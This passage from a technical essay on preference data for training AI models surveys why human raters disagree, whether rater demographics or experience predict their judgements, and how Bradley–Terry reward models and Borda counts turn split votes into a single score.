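Language models offered much less variety. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers in the usual way, by sampling repeatedly from one model, only 15% of sets on average included an answer with traditional values and 30% included one with survival values. When they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this second method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

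The survey probably makes people look more divided than ordinary rating work would, because the researchers wrote answers to bring out differences in values. Few people would disagree about a spreadsheet formula because of their values. But the result also weakens the evidence from studies that found no effect of background, unless the answers being rated in those studies differed enough for people to disagree about them.

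People also disagree about what an assistant should be like before they see any answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what the PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. About 15% mentioned whether it should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, including one who called the idea "very creepy". Nearly half of all participants asked for truthfulness, but some meant citing experts and others meant reporting unpopular views.

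National culture may matter most when people want emotional support. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) reports that countries differed in how much people trusted AI for this purpose, saw benefits in it and intended to use it, even after accounting for demographics. The gap between religious believers and non-believers was far larger than the gaps between followers of different religions. The study measured attitudes towards using AI, not ratings of its answers, but someone who doesn't think a chatbot should offer comfort might well mark down a comforting reply.

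### Group averages and individual raters

A real difference between two groups can be almost useless for predicting what one member will think. Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men would call a certain reply harmful. A survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men would almost certainly detect the difference. But someone who guessed a person's judgement from their sex alone would be right only 55% of the time. Two women would agree with each other in

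0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

of cases, and a woman and a man would agree in

2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%.

The same difference can still determine the final label when a developer takes a majority vote. A panel of five women would call the reply harmful 59% of the time, compared with 41% for five men. With 101 people on each panel, the figures would be about 84% and 16%. A developer may therefore have good reason to balance its panels by sex, even though a rater's sex is a very weak predictor of that rater's judgement.

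The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals resemble their group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much group membership helps predict a person's judgements, using a dataset in which 5,002 Americans made 111,780 judgements about whether online comments were toxic. They trained a model to predict each person's judgements from that person's other judgements. Then they added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.

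Adding demographic information brought no significant improvement. The model scored 62.2 out of 100 for women's labels without gender and 62.3 with it. When the researchers shuffled people into fake gender groups of the same sizes, the score was 62.4. However, the model had already learned from about 20 labels per person, which may have captured any useful information gender would have added. The experiment therefore does not show whether demographics help when a developer knows nothing else about a rater.

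Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which Americans had judged politeness, offensiveness, intimacy, sentiment or safety (the last from DICES), for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 to predict each label from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the rater.

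For raters whose other labels the model had seen, demographics improved predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably for new raters. Most of the gain from demographics came from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies him as well as an ID number does, so the model can learn his habits. Descriptions that fitted many people gave no consistent gain.

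Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) got better predictions from demographics than from ID numbers, and the 2025 tests mainly used one fairly small model. But Orlikowski and colleagues' result fits with Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which people had difficulty guessing someone's opinions from a profile. It also fits with Ali and colleagues' data, in which agreement on toxicity within each group they compared, corrected for chance, was only between 0.33 and 0.44. Women disagreed with each other about as much as men did.

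To learn how a rater judges, a developer would therefore do better to look at the rater's past labels than at their demographic details. This is harder to do for users, who seldom leave a record of which answers they preferred. These results suggest that pairing users with raters of the same age and sex instead would achieve little.

### Experience of the need itself

It may be better to record raters' life experience than their age, sex and ethnicity. Someone who has been in debt may know that "make a budget" is useless advice for a person whose rent is higher than their wages. A wheelchair user may notice that a suggested day out depends on a station without a lift. If Ben once worked in a nail salon, that would explain why he did not assume that the person with the headaches sat at a desk.

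The main datasets, DICES and PRISM, can't show whether experience of illness, disability, debt or having children affects a rater's judgement, because neither routinely records it. DICES records race, gender, age and location. PRISM also records employment, marital status, education, religion and English ability, along with participants' descriptions of their values in their own words.

Parenthood is one of the few such experiences that researchers have examined. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) had people in urban India choose between chatbots' advice about three diseases, and tested whether parents chose differently from other people. The comparison is useful, but it covers which advice parents prefer, not whether they can tell better than others what a worried parent needs.

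Indirect evidence suggests that experience related to the subject affects ratings more than general demographics do. Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ raters tend to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other raters do. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found that raters' attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than their demographics in labels for sexism.

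Experience could also mislead a rater. Someone whose back pain went away with exercise may recommend exercise to a person with a fractured spine. To find out whether experience helps on balance, researchers would need first-party labels from people with a particular problem, and labels from outside raters with and without experience of it. No published study seems to have done this for chatbot answers.

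### Whether models take on raters' views

If raters' backgrounds affect their labels, a model trained on those labels might learn their outlook. In an early study of models' outlooks, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models questions from American opinion polls and compared the models' answers with those of demographic groups. They found, as Orlikowski and colleagues discuss, that models trained for chat tended to settle on a single answer when told to respond as a member of a group, even though real members of the group disagreed with one another.

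Polls like these can show that a model's answers resemble one group's, but not that raters from that group caused the resemblance. The rating guidelines could also have caused it, as could the text the model was trained on before any rater saw its answers.

Zhang and colleagues more recently compared 21 models. In English, all of the models gave answers that leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and these answers covered only 41% of the preferences of the people surveyed. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Raters might have caused part of this pattern, but because the answers changed with the language of the prompt, the text the models learned from in each language is an obvious alternative explanation.

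*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence that raters are not the only source of a reward model's values. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The researchers found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's family of open models, differed in how much they favoured words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", over words about communion, such as "love" and "family". They traced the difference to the original language models. The difference remained when they trained their own reward models on the same kind and amount of preference data, so two developers could buy the same labels from the same raters and still reward different values.

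A rater's background still has some influence. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal amounts of data, and repeated the experiment with seven language models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. In a related experiment, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. The effect of the rater's group was also narrow, since models trained on one group's toxicity ratings did not become noticeably more or less emotionally aware.

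Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about 0.05 higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference was about the same between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings. Liberals and White participants had rated more strictly, so their ratings may have taught the models to avoid more of the answers that seemed cold. But another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they don't report whether Black or conservative users would also have found the higher-scoring models more emotionally aware.

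## What disagreement between raters means

Two raters of the same age, sex and nationality often choose different answers, even when they work from the same guidelines. A preference dataset records every disagreement as one vote for each answer, whatever the cause. Some disagreements come from mistakes that a developer should correct, while others show that users need different things.

### Why two raters choose differently

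*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives "Is coffee good for you?" as an example of an underspecified query, one that leaves out facts that a good answer depends on. Suppose Answer A is a long summary of research on coffee and health, and Answer B briefly says that a few cups a day are fine for most adults. Two raters could prefer different answers for at least six reasons.

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or overlooking a false figure in Answer A. Such a mistake isn't evidence about the user. A second look will usually correct it, and so will adding raters, as long as their mistakes don't all favour the same answer.

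The raters may also have imagined different users. If one pictured a pregnant woman and the other a student with an exam tomorrow, each could be right about what that person needed. A majority vote would then favour whichever user more raters imagined. The developer can give raters the missing facts about the user or train the assistant to ask for them.

Even raters who picture the same user may understand "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Combining their votes mixes answers to three questions, and a worried user may get a reading list because most raters valued information. Clearer guidelines or separate scores for each quality can fix this.

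Differences in values are harder to remove. One rater may think an assistant should always mention risks, while another thinks adults can look them up if they care. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate answers were, from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most contested answers received both a 1 and a 5. Fourteen of these were about politics, geopolitics or religious sects, and ten were about religion and the sacred. Reading the answers more closely probably wouldn't have made these raters agree. Users presumably disagree in the same way, so the developer has to favour some of them or let the answer vary between users.

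Sometimes both answers are equally good. The user loses nothing whichever one wins, and the developer only needs to let raters record a tie.

Finally, a rater may have no preference and choose only because the interface requires a choice. The result looks just like a tie, but the choice may matter a lot to the user. If someone asks whether coffee is safe with their medicine, a safe answer and a dangerous one may look equally good to a rater who knows no pharmacology. The interface should let this rater select "I can't judge" so that the prompt can go to a different rater.

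### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual votes from two datasets to find out which causes of disagreement are common. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs. Nvidia had left the most contested pairs out of its original release, and the researchers put them back.

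The researchers counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
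|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

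Several of these categories involve guesses about the user. In one example, someone has overheard "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. The two answers assume different amounts of physics knowledge, so the better one depends on how much the person knows. In another, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). In one answer, the AI describes itself as a robust database, while in the other it shows a command prompt and waits for input.

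Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and interpretations rather than mistakes. Their table supports this, but less firmly than the percentages suggest. They inferred the causes by comparing the answers and didn't ask the raters for their reasons. Almost any two answers differ in length, so the researchers could easily blame length when one rater had actually missed an error. When three of them independently coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was just under 0.6. Each rater had also judged each pair only once, so the researchers couldn't tell a lasting taste for short answers from a choice the rater might have reversed the next day.

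Reward models' scores did not reflect this disagreement. A model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters broadly agreed, 80% when they diverged, and 82% when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual vote lowered all three figures to between 66% and 69%, but they still did not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

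The researchers had more success with reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number. Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, such a model picked out the disputed pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

### Choices with no preference behind them

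Keeping every vote makes sense only if the votes reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do, citing decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices.

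Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone with no preference, given because the task requires one. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms during the task. It reflects real considerations but may change with the wording, so they recommend better questions and cautious use.
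- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the process, such as a confusing scale or an answer the rater didn't read. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled. Only here do they recommend methods that preserve differences between people.

They propose four tests to distinguish these types. The developer can show a rater the same item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on related items. A different choice on the identical item suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference. A rater who chooses differently when the answers are swapped may be rushing. Inconsistency across related items is harder to interpret, because the rater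 may have no view or an unsettled one.

None of these tests can detect different readings of "helpful". A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will pass them all, even if the developer meant something else. The developer has to ask raters how they understood the word, or compare how groups of raters respond to the same items, to discover the difference.

The researchers applied the retest to PRISM, in which people had scored answers in their own conversations. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Many of those pairs had different answers, which may have deserved different scores, and only 44 had the same prompt, answer and model.

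Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question.

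These figures cover only cases where people had contradicted themselves, so they do not show that more than half of all ratings lack a preference. The researchers also assigned the types partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. A non-attitude about a drug interaction could do more harm than one about a greeting such as "Hi there!"

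An experiment with more typical answers also suggests that many preferences are weak. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

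This shows that written justifications can be unreliable, but it doesn't prove that people had no preference when they chose. The justification page didn't show the two answers side by side, and some participants defended the answer they had originally picked without reporting the swap. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swap. Others may have noticed but said nothing because they trusted the website more than their own memory.

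### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The most striking results in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper come from PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). The raters saw only the prompts, without any answers. For each of several thousand starting prompts, a language model had written 11 versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers selected mainly borderline ones. Raters disagreed strongly, for example, about a question on which objects academic papers most often mention in connection with self-harm.

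Ghafouri and colleagues first checked whether wording affected raters' scores, using three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group also scored these two prompts differently, giving the first 79.6 on average and the second 64.7. In four other pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse, but raters scored it at least 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse.

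For the filtering experiment, they measured inconsistency differently. Three language models sorted prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected among the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random).

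A value well below 1 means the rater gave more similar scores to prompts on the theme than to prompts in general. Most raters averaged below 1.

The paper's appendix suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters had smaller effects than the reported 18.6% of flipped verdicts and 13.2-point shift in average ratings. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

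To test majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. Together these are 28 reversals, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both kinds. Reversals are especially likely in this dataset because its designers aimed to take nearly two-thirds of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can change the verdict.

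Filtering also assumes that a good rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Suppose two people each rate a mild and a severe prompt about weapons, and a mild and a severe prompt about privacy. The first goes by theme, scoring both weapons prompts 80 and both privacy prompts 20. The second goes by severity, scoring the mild prompts 20 and the severe ones 80. The first gets an inconsistency of 0 and the second gets 1.5, so the filter would remove the second rater, who was more discerning. With so few prompts this calculation is only an illustration, but PluriHarms deliberately varies severity, so this could easily have happened there.

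Inconsistency varied about four and a half times as much between themes as between raters, and raters' age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted it. A developer might do better to rewrite questions on the themes where inconsistency was highest than to dismiss raters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

These results are weaker evidence about everyday helpfulness. Rating how harmful a question is without seeing an answer is an unfamiliar, abstract task, and people have few settled views about it. Choosing between a working recipe and one missing the flour is much easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Requests for emotional support or controversial advice fall in between, and nobody has measured how often raters label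 these without having a preference.

### Beliefs about the model

Raters can also disagree because they have different expectations of how capable the model will be after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer route. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If the car will still make mistakes after training, a rater who prefers the short road may be teaching it to take a route where it could drive off the cliff.

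They tested this with videos of a simulated car. Before comparing clips, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then chose between clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The researchers recruited 259 people, analysed 46 per group after attention checks and balancing, and used only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

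A simulation suggests why such beliefs matter. An artificial rater guided an agent across a grid with cliffs, and the agent made some of its moves at random. When half the moves were random, the agent averaged −7.36 points if the rater was given the correct rate and −8.45 if the rater assumed no random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with chatbot answers, but the same reasoning could apply. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. A rater who trusts the model with numbers may prefer an exact dose, while one who doubts it may prefer advice to check with a pharmacist. Both could still agree completely about what the parent needs. Telling them how often the model gets doses wrong might resolve their disagreement, but discussing values would not.

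### Whether strain changes what raters choose

Strain might also change a rater's judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, offer strong validation and take longer to move on to advice. If so, a model trained on their ratings might comfort distressed users in the way that suited exhausted raters.

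This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who rate preferences. The strain they document comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material under heavy workloads with little support. Some of these workers may also rate chatbot answers, but public sources don't show how many do or whether distress carries over.

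What the paper does show is that such an effect, if it existed, could survive averaging. Let *p* be the chance that unaffected raters choose the comforting answer, *f* the share of labels that come from strained raters, and *d* the amount by which strain raises that chance. The overall chance becomes

*p* + *fd*.

If *p* were 0.50, *f* 0.20 and *d* 0.15 (invented numbers), raters would choose the comforting answer 53% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would only make the estimate of that percentage more precise.

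Strain on raters might not show up as disagreement. If everyone at one vendor has been reading about violence all month, they may all start to prefer comforting answers and agree with each other as often as before. To detect this, a developer could check whether a rater's choices change as their recent exposure to distressing prompts increases, for the same type of prompt and the same guidelines. This check requires work histories, which companies rarely publish.

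### Noise, information or a faulty question

Researchers differ over what to assume when they don't know why raters disagree. The oldest approach treats disagreement as noise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) traces this approach to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which infers one correct label from several error-prone judges. The approach works well when a correct label exists. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) accepts it for disagreements caused by inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, but would preserve disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experience.

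Defenders of the noise view can reply that modern versions go beyond a simple majority vote and can estimate how reliable each rater is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such tools exist, but argue that a model of errors can't by itself distinguish a rater with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording. The second rater's label may become useful if the developer asks a better question, but the first rater has no opinion to recover.

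Others want to keep disagreement as information. *Judging with Confidence* trains AI judges to predict the whole distribution of human judgements, including splits such as 60–40. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of those raters' scores in PluriHarms. That improvement would be hard to explain if the ratings were pure noise. But Ghafouri and colleagues found many cases of raters contradicting themselves in the same data, so a developer who keeps every vote will treat some careless ratings as minority opinions.

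A third group attributes disagreement to missing context in the question. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues propose choosing a context first and then judging which answer suits it. *Contextualized Evaluations* does this by adding invented follow-up questions and answers to a prompt. For the coffee question, these might establish that the user is pregnant and drinks five cups a day. Raters would then have less to guess, but the developer would have to decide which contexts to include and how common each one is.

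Giving raters more context doesn't always make them agree. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a small test in which human judges agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% on prompts rewritten for a particular user. The 40% figure is very uncertain, with a margin of 43 points. A drop would make sense, though, because the judges had more requirements to track and had to judge on behalf of someone whose tastes they might not share.

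In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) choose a remedy for disagreement by measuring how unsure each rater is as well as how far raters differ. If everyone is unsure, the item probably lacks context, so they add some. If raters are confident but opposed, the raters discuss the case and write a new guideline. In two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic a comment is, added context reduced uncertainty by 21% and 26% in the most ambiguous tenth of cases. Guidelines from discussion reduced disagreement by 22% and 11% in the most disputed tenth.

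Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, perhaps because people who now understood a comment objected to different things. Discussion also carries a risk when raters are judging for someone else. In Chu and colleagues' study of search conversations, it brought outsiders almost into complete agreement but didn't make them better at telling which conversation the user had preferred.

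Each of these views fits some of the causes of disagreement, so they conflict only when a developer has to apply one rule to millions of labels instead of judging each split on its own. For everyday prompts, Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason not to discard contested pairs by default, because most of the differences they found are ones that users could reasonably care about. But without retesting the raters, nobody can tell how many of their votes to trust.

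### Finding the cause of one split

In the earlier example of the person who keeps getting headaches after work, Ana preferred the list of quick remedies, and Ben preferred the answer with warning signs and questions. If 100 raters compared these two answers and split 50–50, a developer could investigate the disagreement as follows.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair two weeks later | About 50 repeat their choice | No preference, or answers of equal quality |
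| Ask raters to reread and confirm their choice | Most of one side switch and name something they missed | A slip |
| Say that the user works at a desk and rarely takes painkillers | Nearly everyone chooses the remedies | An underspecified prompt |
| Ask separately which answer is more informative, supportive and actionable | Raters agree on each quality but still split overall | Different readings of "helpful", or different priorities |
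| Define "helpful" precisely and supply the same facts about the user | Confident raters still split, and repeat their choices | Different values, or different beliefs about the model |
| Offer "equally good" and "I can't judge" | Most choose one of these | A tie, or a lack of knowledge |

The same retest result can have different explanations. If 75 of the 100 raters repeat their choice, 50 of the raters may have firm preferences while the other 50 choose at random. Or everyone may lean towards one answer and choose it about 85% of the time. A third round wouldn't separate these explanations, because under both, an average of 62.5 raters would choose the same answer all three times. The developer would learn more by retesting each rater on many prompts, which would show whether some raters are steady and others erratic.

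To check whether two answers are equally good or the raters don't know enough to tell them apart, the developer could add a third answer with a serious fault, such as advice to double the dose of painkillers whenever the headache returns. Raters who understand the subject should reject it. Those who can't tell that it's worse than the other two shouldn't be judging this prompt, even if they often agree with one another.

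Running all six tests with 100 raters would take several hundred judgements per prompt, so a developer could afford it only for a small sample of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a cheaper routine check in which raters see 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who answers almost at random on easy items, but not to rank ordinary raters. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeated items, their true rate of consistency could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

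## How a reward model turns many judgements into one score

A standard reward model gives each answer only one number, whatever makes raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer Answer A, which lists quick remedies for the person with headaches, and 40% prefer Answer B, which includes warning signs and questions. Most reward models handle such a split with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

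### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If *r*A and *r*B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

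The developer has the votes and needs the scores, so training works backwards. It adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) set out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ [*c*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, and Σ sums over all of them. For comparison *i*, *c*ᵢ is 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model currently gives the first answer, calculated with the formula above. The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the answers raters chose.

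If many raters judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the share who chose A. For the headache answers, the score gap is therefore

*r*A − *r*B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

A real reward model rarely sees the same pair often. It learns from similar prompts instead, so it only approximates this result.

The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. In the standard theory, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* sets out, the trained assistant's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

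(original probability) × exp(*k* × score),

where *k* is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the assistant was originally as likely to give A as B. With *k* = 1, it gives A 60% of the time. With *k* = 10 this rises to 98%, and with *k* = 20 to 99.97%. Strong optimisation gives A to practically everyone, including the 40% who would prefer B if users are split in the same way as raters.

Weaker optimisation doesn't help them much. With *k* = 1 the assistant chooses at random, without regard to who is asking, so people get the answer they prefer only

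0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Giving everyone A would suit 60%. To do better than that, the assistant has to find out which kind of person it is talking to.

### Majorities and changes in the pool

Many developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority choice, which exaggerates the split. If 60% of raters prefer A, a panel of three will choose A with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

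A reward model trained on the verdicts of many such panels would learn a gap of ln(0.648 / 0.352) = 0.61 instead of 0.41. With panels of 101 raters, A would win about 98% of the time and the gap would be about 3.9. Larger panels would therefore increase the model's confidence that A is better, although the same 40% of people would still disagree.

The result also depends on who the raters are. If the developer changes vendors and only 45% of the new raters prefer A, the gap becomes ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20. Strong optimisation then gives everyone B, even though the users and their headaches have not changed.

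Developers can avoid the exaggeration by training on the share of votes for each answer, called a soft label. But Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between scores. A gap of 0.41 could mean that 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, or that everybody slightly prefers A and chooses it six times out of ten. The assistant has reason to try to tell users apart only in the first case.

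Most pairs of answers get only one vote, so the data can't show how much people disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model trained on such data reflected the preferences of a whole population. Three people looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only at 0.57 when several answers could be right.

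To improve the model, the researchers had Llama 3 vote ten times on every training pair, then trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the votes were more one-sided. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several valid answers and barely changed for the others. The comparison itself relies on guesses, because the three annotators were estimating what other people would want. Still, asking raters to predict how users would split lets someone who prefers A record that many users would prefer B.

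### Strength of need

A vote for A counts the same whether the rater thinks A is slightly better or far better. Suppose that the 60% of users who prefer A would do nearly as well with B, while A is useless to the other 40%:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

B is far better on average, but A wins the comparison by 60 to 40. The reward model again learns a gap of 0.41, so the optimised assistant gives everyone A.

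This assumes that people always choose the answer that is worth more to them. If they hesitate when they hardly care, their votes do carry some information about strength. If people picked their usual answer 85% of the time when the preference was strong and 71% when it was slight, as the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests, A's share of the vote would be

0.6 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 48.6%,

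and B would narrowly win. In this example A wins only if people with a slight preference for it choose it more than about 73% of the time.

Hired raters may not hesitate over the same choices as users, however, because the outcome doesn't affect them. A rater might find the choice easy after picturing one user with a desk job, or hard because they can't tell what the user's job is. Raters who consider everyone who might have sent the prompt, and how much each stands to lose, could all vote for B. The formula can't correct for raters who don't consider these things.

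Ratings of how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one could help, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces them to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input "hidden context". It could be the rater's identity or mood, the instructions they were following, or the user they had in mind.

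They give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The chatbot will mention the grant less often if the company trains it on users' votes. This saves most students a little reading, but poorer students may miss aid that is worth a great deal to them.

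What does a reward model compute when the context is hidden? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For an answer *a*, this is

BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) × Σ P(*a* preferred to *b*),

where *m* is the number of possible answers, the sum runs over every answer *b*, and the probability is an average over the hidden contexts. (An answer compared with itself counts as one half.) The theorem states that the reward model gives *a* a higher score than *b* exactly when BC(*a*) is greater than BC(*b*).

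The proof requires a finite set of answers, unlimited data, and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. The reward model must also be flexible enough to give any answer any score, and its training must include a small penalty on large scores. No real project meets all these conditions. A developer usually compares answers that its own model tends to write. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes another difference from an election, which is that the model changes as the data comes in. The theorem describes the result that the method aims for and would reach under ideal conditions.

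With only two answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three, it can go against one. Add an Answer C, which lists the same warning signs as B but asks no questions. Suppose that 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Leaving out the comparison of each answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order, the averages are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
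- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

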